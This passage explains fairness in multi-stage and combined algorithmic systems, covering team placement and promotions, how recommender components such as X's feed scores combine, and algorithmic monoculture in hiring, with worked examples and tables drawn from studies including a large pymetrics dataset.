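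Whether a team placement helps an employee depends on the reward that follows, such as a promotion or a team bonus. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan describe a company that has trouble keeping minority employees and therefore hires its most talented minority candidates into the same team, so they can support one another. These employees then compete with one another for a single promotion, while equally talented majority employees stand out on weaker teams. If the company instead spreads the talented minority employees across weaker teams, where each is the strongest member, they do better on promotions but worse on team bonuses. Such placements can also arise without a plan. For example, if strong majority candidates turn down a job maintaining old code, recruiters may approach minority candidates who are less confident of a better offer.

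A company might also place every minority employee beside a stronger majority colleague. It might do this to give minority employees mentors or to make sure they are never the best on their team. Suppose Noor is from the minority, Paul is from the majority, and both have a qualification of 0.6. The company pairs Noor with a colleague at 0.8 and Paul with one at 0.4. Each pair has one promotion, and the manager may favor the stronger person by up to 0.2, the difference between their qualifications. If the manager uses the full 0.2, Noor's chance of promotion is 40% and Paul's is 60%, whatever the company's motive was.

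### Before or after selection

Whether such a gap counts as unfair can depend on when one measures it. Suppose Lena and Omar are similar, at a distance of 0.05. The company gives each a 0.1 chance of a job and never hires both. If hired, Lena has a 0.7 chance of promotion and Omar has a 0.2 chance.

Before selection, Lena's chance of being both hired and promoted is 0.07 and Omar's is 0.02, so the gap is 0.05 and the pipeline is fair. After selection, the gap is 0.5, ten times the permitted distance. In general, if both people have the same chance p of being selected, the gap measured before selection is p times the gap measured after it. A more selective first stage therefore allows more inequality in the second stage while the pipeline still counts as fair.

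Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan illustrate this with a job offer that states the new employee's chance of promotion after a year. Lena and Omar would be equally likely to receive such a letter, but Omar's would be much less attractive. They suggest that the later measure matters more when a long time passes between the stages, as it does between hiring and promotion. If an interview immediately follows résumé screening and leads to the only result people care about, the earlier measure may be enough.

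Two people with equal average scores can still be treated differently. Suppose Danielle's offer always states a 70% chance of promotion, while Charlie's states 100% seven times out of ten and 0% otherwise. Both have a 70% chance overall, but Charlie learns from his offer whether he will be promoted, and Danielle doesn't. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan therefore also define a stricter test, which compares the full range of scores each person might receive but allows small differences between individual scores.

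### Choosing teams for rules that don't exist yet

A company could test the whole pipeline as one unit, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed how it pays or promotes people. The alternative is to make the selection stage robust, meaning that it stays fair under a whole family of later scoring rules:

1. Whoever controls the later stage declares a limit on its rules. For any two people in any two teams, the limit gives the largest difference that a permitted rule could make between their scores.
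2. For each pair of people u and v, the selector sorts the teams that include either of them into clusters. Within a cluster, every permitted rule must score u and v within D(u,v) of each other.
3. The selector uses a method that gives u and v similar chances of landing in each cluster, with any difference limited in proportion to D(u,v).
4. The company can then use any rule within the declared limit, including one it invents years later, and gaps in the final results stay within a fixed multiple of D(u,v).

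Similar people therefore have similar chances of working with any given group of colleagues. Noor and Paul should each be equally likely to work with the stronger or the weaker colleague, which would give both a 50% chance of promotion.

One natural limit is that if v took u's place on a team and everyone else stayed the same, v's score must be within D(u,v) of the score u would have received. Under this limit, PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling are both robust for chances measured before selection. If u has the higher overall chance of a place, both methods choose any given set of colleagues with u at least as often as with v. The differences therefore all have the same sign, so they can't add up to more than the gap in overall chances. The final gap is then at most the selection gap plus the scoring gap, or twice D(u,v).

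WeightedSampling fails when fairness is judged by people's chances after they are selected. Suppose 1,001 people apply for 11 places, and their scores add up to 1. A star applicant has a score of 0.5, u has 0 and v has 0.01. The method awards only one place by score. u can never win that place, so when u is selected, the star holds it half the time. When v is selected, v holds it about half the time, so the star holds it less often. u therefore works with the star 50% of the time and v only 26%, although they are almost identical. Under a rule that promoted nobody on the star's team, u and v would have very different prospects.

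Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan offer another method for this case. To fill k places, it tosses a separate weighted coin for each applicant. If at least k people win, it picks k of the winners at random, and otherwise it starts again. When the weights add up to at least 1.5k, this seldom takes many rounds. But the guarantee they prove is loose, and would permit a gap between two people's chances of selection more than ten times the distance between them.

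A different limit suits companies that need a particular mix, such as three engineers and two designers. If later rules consider only how many people of each type and quality a team contains, the company can fix those numbers and choose fairly within each type. The restriction on quotas also applies here, so the share selected from each type can't differ too much between types.

Some scoring rules produce unfair results even when selection is fair. Suppose a company hires two of three equally able people, a, b and c. The manager never promotes anyone from the pair a and b, always promotes both a and c, and promotes b and c half the time. Fair selection requires all three pairs to be equally likely, which makes the chances of being hired and promoted 1/3 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/2 for c. No other way of selecting the pairs would be fair, so the company has to change the rule.

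The selector needs to know the declared limit on later rules but not the rules themselves, and the manager doesn't need to know how selection worked. Overestimating the limit is safe but leaves fewer ways to select people. If later rules ignore a person's colleagues altogether, any fair selection method will do. However, the manager must not choose a rule in response to who was selected, for example by switching to equal bonuses because the person due the largest one is unpopular.

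### What a stage-by-stage audit misses

An auditor of the hiring stage would find that Noor and Paul were equally likely to get a job. An auditor of promotions would look inside each team and find a gap of 0.2 between two people at a distance of 0.2. Nobody would compare Noor with Paul, because they never work together. Comparing the average quality of teams wouldn't be enough either, because a company can balance every team's average and still rank each minority member below a majority counterpart.

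An auditor could in principle find the gap by tracking people through to the final result, but a company that hires one team produces only one outcome. The unfairness is in how likely each possible team was to be hired, so the auditor needs to run the selection method many times or examine how it works.

This also makes deliberate discrimination easy to disguise. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan show that a company can draw up a list of acceptable teams and then find a lottery over that list that satisfies individual fairness at the hiring stage. Such a lottery exists whenever similar people appear on similar numbers of the listed teams and some of those teams together include everyone in the pool exactly once. A college could use such a list to ensure a mix of interests in each class, but an employer could use one to keep minority candidates from ever being the strongest on their team. To tell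 these uses apart, an auditor would have to obtain the list and count how often similar people appear beside stronger colleagues.

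## Recommender systems: when improving each component is enough

A recommender system selects which posts, products or jobs a user sees, usually by merging the scores of several models. An item's place in the list depends on what else is available, just as a candidate's place in a cohort does.

The "For You" feed on the social network X is a well-documented example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the 2025 version of the system starts from about 1,700 candidate posts. In the version that X (2026) released in May, one model retrieves posts that match the user's past activity, and another predicts the chance of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, a reply or a block. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, which is negative for reactions such as blocks and reports, and adds up the results. The weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction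 is worth. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. In August 2026, X cut the weight of a reply to 5.

Other systems multiply scores. For example, a bookseller might multiply the chance that a user clicks on a book by the rating the user would then give it. Different teams often build these models, so the obvious policy is for each team to make its own model fair. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, asked whether this makes the combined system fair. Dwork and Ilvento had proved that fair components can be unfair when combined, for instance when advertisers compete to show ads to the same person, but their proof doesn't show how often this happens in real systems.

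### Two ways to measure a fair ranking

Wang and colleagues use two group measures. One, the exposure gap, depends only on items' positions in the ranking. An item at rank r receives exposure of 1/r^w, where w sets how quickly attention falls off. With their value of w, 0.65, first place counts 1, second 0.64 and tenth 0.22. The gap is the difference between two groups' total exposure, divided by their sum. If the groups are the same size and one receives 60% of the exposure, the gap is 0.2. The measure resembles demographic parity because it ignores whether users want the items.

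Pairwise accuracy is closer to equal opportunity. It is how often the system ranks an item that a user clicked above an item from the other group that the user didn't click. The gap is the difference between the two groups' accuracy.

### Equal scores, unequal products

Suppose a bookseller ranks four books by women and four by men. For each book, one model predicts a 10% or 30% chance of a click, and another predicts a rating of 2 or 4 stars.

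| Chance of a click | Predicted rating | Books by women | Books by men | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each model treats the groups identically. Both groups average a 20% chance of a click and 3 stars, and each model gives its higher score to half of each group. But the product of the two scores averages 0.7 for women and 0.6 for men. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance is 0 for men but 0.1 for women, because for women the books more likely to be clicked also have higher ratings.

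If the bookseller adds the scores, counting ten times the click chance plus the rating, both groups average 5, but the books stay in the same order. A page with room for three books would show two by women and one by a man. A page with room for five would show two by women and three by men, because women's other two books are at the bottom. Whether either result is unfair depends partly on whether the predictions are right. If the books by women that readers click on are also the ones they enjoy, the ranking reflects what they want.

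### When fair scores combine fairly

Wang and colleagues call a component fair if both groups have the same median score. They prove that multiplying the scores of fair components gives a fair combined score if, within each group, the logarithms of each component's scores and of the combined scores are all symmetrically distributed. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean, so the medians add up as means always do.

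The conditions don't require the two scores to be independent. The conditions hold in the bookseller's example, and the top half of the list contains two books from each group. But equal medians guarantee only that half of each group lands in the top half. That is a weak guarantee for a system like X's, where the top half of the candidates would be about 850 posts. Users see the very top of the list, where the group whose two scores rise and fall together has an advantage.

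Wang and colleagues illustrated the difference with simulations. They drew 1,000 items per group and gave one group higher average scores on both components. They "fixed" a component by giving each item in the lower-scoring group the score of the item with the same rank in the other group. In one dataset, the components were independent. In the other, they were negatively correlated in the lower-scoring group, so items that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other.

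| Components fixed | Exposure gap, independent scores | Exposure gap, opposed scores in one group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| First | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.04, in the other direction | 0.25 |

The remaining gap of 0.25 is more likely due to the spread of the combined scores than to the loss of symmetry that Wang and colleagues suggest, because the combined scores in this dataset should still be nearly symmetric. After both fixes, the other group's combined scores spread about one and a half times as widely, so its items fill most of the top places, where exposure is greatest.

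A rougher fix, which rescales each group's scores to the same average and spread, reduced the gap in the second dataset to 0.23 or 0.15, depending on which component it was applied to. Applying it to both left a gap of 0.39, probably because rescaled scores average zero, so about half are negative. Two low scores then multiply to give a high one, while a high score and a low score give a negative one. The group with opposed scores mostly has one high and one low score, so its combined scores are mostly negative.

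Pairwise accuracy can also differ between the components and the combined ranking. Suppose a system ranks books by multiplying their scores on two components. Users clicked on two books by women, which score 1 and 4 on the first component and 4 and 1 on the second. Nobody clicked on two books by men, which score 2 and 3 on the first and 3 and 2 on the second. On either component alone, the women's books outscore the men's in half the comparisons. But the women's books both have a product of 4 and the men's both have 6, so the combined ranking puts both women's books below both men's.

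Wang and colleagues offer a condition for this measure too, but as printed it requires the system's accuracy to equal the sum of its components' accuracies. If two components were each right 70% of the time, the system would have to be right 140% of the time, which is impossible. Their explanation of when fairness carries over is sound without the formula. If both components put every pair of items in the same order, their product does too, so the system is as accurate for each group as the components are. Strong positive correlation between components therefore helps, provided it holds in both groups.

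### Testing a repair before building it

Since the result depends on the data, Wang and colleagues propose simulating repairs before retraining any model. An engineer adjusts one component's stored scores to imitate a fair version of that component, merges them with the other scores as usual, and measures the fairness of the final ranking. Repeating this for each component, and then for all of them together, shows how much separate repairs could improve the system. It can also reveal components whose biases cancel out, so that repairing only one would make the system less fair.

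They tested this on German credit records, ranking people by the product of four attributes. Men initially received 61% of the exposure, a gap of 0.22. Repairing one attribute at a time reduced the gap to between 0.17 and 0.20, and repairing all four reduced it to 0.07.

The main test used a large commercial recommender with three components, one that predicts clicks and two that predict satisfaction. At first the system ranked the clicked item higher 59% of the time for one group and 74% for the other. The table shows the pairwise accuracy gap in the simulation and after retraining the models with a penalty for treating the groups differently.

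| Component repaired | Gap in simulation | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | |
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

Repairing every component separately removed most of the gap, although nobody trained the system as a whole to be fair. The components' scores were mostly correlated, which fits the explanation about agreement.

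The simulation was less useful for choosing where to start. It ranked the first satisfaction model as the best single repair and the second as the worst, but retraining gave the opposite order. The comparison isn't exact because the retrained models used somewhat different data, but a company with time for only one repair could have picked the wrong model by relying on the simulation.

A repair can also produce a small gap between groups while lowering one group's accuracy. The simulated repairs in the table raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy to 76% and left the other group's at 74%. A simpler repair, which matched the groups' scores without regard to clicks, achieved a similar gap of 0.024 but lowered the better-served group's accuracy from 74% to 65%.

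*Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for content filters. These filters reject an item if any of several classifiers flags it, and acceptable items from every group should be equally likely to be rejected. On a public dataset of online comments, correcting three classifiers separately was more accurate than training a single classifier on the combined decision, at the same level of fairness.

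Atwood and colleagues change which cases count as a component's mistakes. A classifier for insults may wrongly flag a comment that isn't an insult but breaks another rule. The system should reject that comment anyway, so they compare groups only on comments that break no rule. If no two classifiers flag the same comment, the chance of rejection is the sum of the separate chances, so equal rates across groups for each classifier guarantee equal rates for the whole system. Real classifiers overlap, which removes the guarantee, but the method still helped in a commercial filter. It lowered the ratio of a minority group's wrongful rejection rate to the baseline group's by 35% for one group and 17% for another, while a measure of the classifiers' average performance fell by 4%.

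### Users who want different things

These tests concern the people whose work the system ranks or filters. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) is about the people who receive the recommendations. Hsu and colleagues argue that a system can serve one group badly even if every prediction is equally accurate for all groups, because the groups may want different things but the system applies one set of weights to everyone.

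Suppose a job site can recommend one of three jobs. Users click on job A 60% of the time and apply 10% of the time. The figures are 50% and 25% for job B, and 35% and 30% for job C. A majority group, 80% of users, values a click at 0.8 and an application at 0.2. The other 20% value a click at 0.2 and an application at 0.8. The site shows everyone the job with the highest weighted score.

| Site's weights for clicks and applications | Job shown | Value to majority | Value to minority | Average value | Equality score |
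|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | C | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A site that maximizes average value adopts the majority's tastes. Equal weights would lower average value by about 5% but raise the value to the minority by half. The site could instead use different weights for each group, but Hsu and colleagues note that companies avoid this because treating users differently by demographic group raises legal concerns.

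Hsu and colleagues' equality score for two groups is 1 minus the square of the difference between their shares of the value. In the first row, the shares are 71% and 29%, so the score is 0.82. The score assumes that a given amount of value means the same to both groups, which data on clicks and applications can't establish.

Hsu and colleagues also examine retrieval, which narrows millions of items to a few hundred or thousand before any scoring. If retrieval misses the best jobs for one group, no choice of scoring weights can bring them back. The researchers propose judging retrieval by the best item it finds, counting every kind of response equally. They also give a lower bound on the gap in value that poor retrieval causes, but it doesn't always hold, because users may not value responses equally. A job with a 90% chance of a click and a 30% chance of an application scores 1.2 on their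 measure, and one with a 50% chance of each scores 1.0. But users who value clicks at 0.2 and applications at 0.8 get 0.42 from the first and 0.50 from the second.

To choose the weights, they use Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning a system whose inner workings are unknown:

1. Try some weights on users and record the average value and the equality score.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both results for weights not yet tried, and how uncertain each prediction is.
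3. Choose the next weights where the model expects the largest improvement on the best tradeoffs found so far.
4. Repeat with the new results.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on public datasets of films, clothing and electronics, and on one synthetic dataset. They gave 80% of users one set of tastes and 20% another, and began with models that were about equally accurate for both groups. On all four datasets, their method achieved significantly higher equality scores than random search or a version of it that maximized only average value. On the electronics data, their method's average value was slightly lower than that of random search.

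The tastes were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how much real groups' tastes differ. The researchers also made the problem harder by reversing one of the two responses in the clothing and electronics data, because the originals were positively correlated. When users usually click on the jobs they apply for, most weights produce similar recommendations, so a difference in tastes matters little. Fairness is therefore easier to achieve when components agree, for users as well as for the people whose work the system ranks.

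### Measuring a live system

Repairing the components can't remove a gap that the merging formula creates. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 algorithm on posts about the 2024 US election, comparing sources of low and high credibility rather than demographic groups. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for low-credibility posts and 46% for high-credibility ones. Because the formula adds reactions together, many likes can make up for few replies. Changing the formula's weights barely narrowed the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. A different formula, which held back a post until the system predicted enough replies and quotes, did narrow the gap.

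Companies often measure the whole system late. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven large technology companies in 2022. One said that each module "requires different debiasing." Specialist fairness teams usually joined only once a model was running on real users, and most participants could choose whether to follow their advice. Some of this delay is hard to avoid, since past data can't fully predict how users will respond to a new ranking.

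A company can also correct the finished list. In *FAIRGate*, a 2026 proposal, a language model selects a fairness policy and plans a repair, and ordinary code carries it out. A final check can reject the result, for example if the new list differs too much from what the user has liked before. Correcting the finished list avoids the composition problem, but correcting it by demographic group requires knowing each item's group when the correction is made, and Wang and colleagues note that systems often lack this information.

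Outsiders have much less access. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code backwards from the feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's May 2026 release added a small pretrained model that outsiders can use to run retrieval and ranking themselves, but its scores may differ from those of the full model that ranks users' feeds.

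## Many employers, one screening vendor

When colleges decide independently, each application gives a student another chance, but a further application adds much less when the decision-makers all rely on the same tool. Suppose four employers each reject 42% of applicants, and every applicant is equally likely to be rejected. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all four reject someone is 0.42⁴, or about 3%. If they all use one model with one cut-off, that chance is 42%.

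| Employers that pass the applicant | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 42% |
| One | 17% | 0% |
| Two | 36% | 0% |
| Three | 33% | 0% |
| Four | 11% | 58% |

An audit of any single employer couldn't tell these two markets apart, because each employer passes 58% of applicants in both.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from agriculture, where a single disease can ruin every farm that plants the same crop. Researchers call the alternative polyculture. A person suffers systemic rejection when every decision-maker they apply to rejects them.

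Individual fairness doesn't rule this out. For the two students whose chances at each college were 0.5 and 0.1, applying to a second, independent college widened the gap between their chances of getting a place. If the two colleges instead share one random draw for each student, the chances stay at 0.5 and 0.1. The gap stays at 0.4, which is within its limit, but only because neither student gains anything from the second application.

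In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this arbitrary rule usually wrongs nobody, because applicants have no general right to a sensible decision from a private employer. But an algorithm that replaces a thousand managers applies its own arbitrary rules everywhere, so a qualified person whom it misjudges may lose a large share of the opportunities in a field. Creel and Hellman argue that a loss on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. Equal error rates between groups don't solve this, since the algorithm can err at the same rate in every group and still misjudge the same people at every employer.

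Cathy O'Neil describes such a case in a book that *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites. Kyle Behm kept failing to get jobs, and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

### A better tool that makes hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm may not reduce hiring mistakes overall, even though employers might accept repeated mistakes about a few people to get that benefit. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The first firm hires the person at the top of its ranking, and the second hires the highest-ranked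 person still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. When an evaluator ranks them, each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. The algorithm is a little more accurate. Each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by 2.2, so the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

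| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each averages 123.9, slightly less than if neither had.

This happens because a shared ranking gives the second firm no new information. The algorithm puts the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires them. Two separate evaluators are each less accurate than the algorithm, but both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time because the second can catch the first one's mistake.

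Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, a firm must do better on average when the firm hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

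The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used their own evaluators. The loss disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, and it depends on the kind of mistakes evaluators make. Sharing a ranking has no effect under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better using the first firm's ranking than consulting an equally accurate independent evaluator. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

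### Who goes without a job

A small loss in average quality can still come with a large change in who gets hired. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs, fewer than the applicants. Firms see only a score that equals an applicant's true value plus an error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score, while under polyculture each firm's score has its own independent error. Firms make offers to everyone above a cut-off, applicants take the offer they like best, and the cut-offs adjust until every job is filled.

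An applicant therefore gets a job under monoculture if their one score is above the cut-off, and under polyculture if their highest score is. Polyculture gives applicants more chances to clear the cut-off, so the cut-off has to be higher than under monoculture, or firms would hire too many people. The same number of applicants go without a job under both.

Suppose there are jobs for half the applicants, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If all firms share one score, the cut-off is 0.5. If 25 firms score people independently, the cut-off is about 0.96.

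| Applicant's true value | Chance of a job, one shared score | Chance of a job, 25 independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% |

With a shared score, one in five of the applicants at 0.8 gets no job anywhere because of a single error. Their places go to weaker applicants who were lucky. Peng and Garg prove that independent firms come close to hiring exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows, as long as very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when very large errors are common, independent scoring approaches a lottery.

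If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their true values, the shared score in this example is individually fair, since everyone's chance of a job equals their value. The independent scores are not individually fair, because applicants at 0.6 and 0.4 are only 0.2 apart but their chances are 98% and 0%. Employers would still prefer the independent scores, and so would most strong applicants.

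In this model, monoculture also means that everyone who is hired gets their first choice, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all of them. Extra applications bring no advantage, so people who can apply widely don't gain at the expense of those who can't.

### Four million applications

Until recently, nobody outside the vendors had data on how the same applicant fared at many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. It analyzes 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

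Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. Employers made the final decisions, but Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters couldn't have read them all.

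The vendor, pymetrics, tests for fairness and tries to remove bias from every model it builds. In an earlier study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact.

Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. About 84% of applicants applied only once, while 35,712 applied exactly four times and 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% figure represents only about 20 people.

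To decide whether these rates are high, the researchers compared them with what independent decisions would produce. Suppose Priya applies to positions X, Y and Z. The observed rate counts how often someone like Priya fails at all three. The baseline asks how often three unrelated people would all fail if one applied to X, one to Y and one to Z. If position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, the baseline for Priya is

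(1 − s_X)(1 − s_Y)(1 − s_Z),

and the overall baseline is the average of such products across applicants. It allows for the fact that some people apply to stricter positions. Someone whose four positions each reject 60% has a 13% chance of failing at all of them even if the decisions are independent, so the 3% in the idealized market is only a rough guide to the real baseline.

The observed rate was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined. Very little of this excess came from employers using the same model. Employers shared 42 models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Most of the agreement was between different models from the same vendor.

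Bommasani and colleagues then asked whether people could have avoided rejection by applying elsewhere. They sampled 1,000 applicants and had pymetrics run their game results through 495 models, which worked for 939 of the applicants. None of the 939 failed every model. The person with the fewest recommendations got 52, but would fail all ten of ten randomly chosen models about a third of the time.

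Since nobody applies to every job, the researchers also ran a more realistic simulation. They drew each person's applications from the models that person had faced and all the models that shared an applicant with those, an average of 145 models per person. It took 25 applications for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

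### Why the rejections agree

The cause of the excess over the baseline is unclear. Some applicants are stronger than others, so employers' decisions would agree to some extent even if each employer used a separate, independent tool. Suppose half of all applicants pass any employer's screen 80% of the time and the other half pass 36% of the time. The average is 58%, as before. The chance of four rejections is 0.2% for the stronger half and 16.8% for the weaker half, so 8.5% of all applicants fail everywhere. The baseline would still be 3%, because it treats each applicant's four results as if they came from four unrelated people.

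The data contain no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so comparing the results with the baseline can't show whether the people who failed everywhere were unsuited to all the jobs or were rejected because of errors that the models share. People who fail may also be more likely to apply again, which would raise the failure rate among those with many applications.

Another source of agreement is the reuse of game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics used the stored results for any application in between. A person who played badly because they were ill carried that result to every employer for most of a year. This follows from sharing a vendor, but two vendors that relied on the same standardized test would have the same problem. Letting people play again would help someone who had a bad day, but not someone whose usual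 play the models consistently score too low. The vendor's records could help separate the two cases by showing whether a person's outcomes at different employers agree less when they come from different game sessions.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The results were close to what independent decisions would produce. If the companies decided independently, 33.3% of applicants would be expected to hear from nobody after four applications, and 6.4% after ten. The observed figures were 28.9% and 3.2%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

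This comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists had made the résumés equally appealing, which removed the differences between strong and weak applicants that would lead real employers to agree. They also usually didn't send the same résumé twice, so Bommasani and colleagues counted résumés as one applicant if they matched on characteristics such as name, age group and club membership, although other details differed. Employers' decisions are therefore more likely to look independent in these data, whether or not the employers share a vendor. A better test would follow real people who apply both to employers with one vendor and to employers with several.

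The researchers differ in how confidently they describe the result. In Smith's interview with them, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Kathleen Creel says that the study was the first to show the effect in real hiring data, while Sarah Bana says that it contains no causal evidence. Bana's description is safer, because the study shows that rejections by this vendor's models cluster on the same people but doesn't show how much of the clustering would disappear if the employers used different vendors.

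### Fair in total, unfair by position

The same data contain a second result that doesn't depend on the baseline. In the vendor's pooled recommendations, every racial group has an impact ratio above 0.8, which agrees with an analysis pymetrics had published. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested. They tested a group at a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race.

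| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 15% and 19%. If applications from both groups had been recommended at these positions at the same rate as those from the most successful group, about 40,800 more would have gone forward.

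Pooling can hide such gaps when they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job. The tool recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. It recommends 110 people from each group in total, so the pooled ratio is 1, but the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.5.

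Pooling positions can also hide gaps by diluting them. Suppose the vendor recommends 60% of both Black and white applicants for nine positions, but 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for a tenth position of the same size. The pooled ratio is 0.95. Bana tells Smith that the data roughly show cancellation, but dilution probably explains more of the hidden gaps. Only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so strong gaps in the opposite direction were rare.

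In the Berkeley admissions case, the university's totals suggested a bias that was absent from most departments. Here the totals look fair, but the figures for many individual positions do not. The separate figures matter more here because employers decide on each position separately. A Black applicant whom the finance model rejects gains nothing when a different Black applicant gets a warehouse job. US guidelines also assess each job on its own.

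Within a position, a gap can also go unnoticed if groups are defined too broadly. When the researchers compared groups defined by both race and sex, they found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The true figures for all groups may be higher, because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race, which left many positions with too few people to test.

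It isn't clear why these gaps remained after the vendor tried to remove them. Bana suspects that behavior in the games is a stand-in for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and she notes that someone close to poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse. A model that treats groups equally in its training data may also stop doing so when the applicants differ from the people in that data.

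### The same number of jobs

If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, so monoculture can't shut more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan develop this objection into a general critique. Even when every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list. The idealized market at the start of this section seems to show otherwise only because passing a screen isn't the same as getting a job.

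Suppose 100 people apply to four employers that each interview 58 and hire 10. With one shared model, 58 people get at least one interview. With independent models, about 97 do. In both cases 40 people get jobs, but fewer people can compete for them under the shared model.

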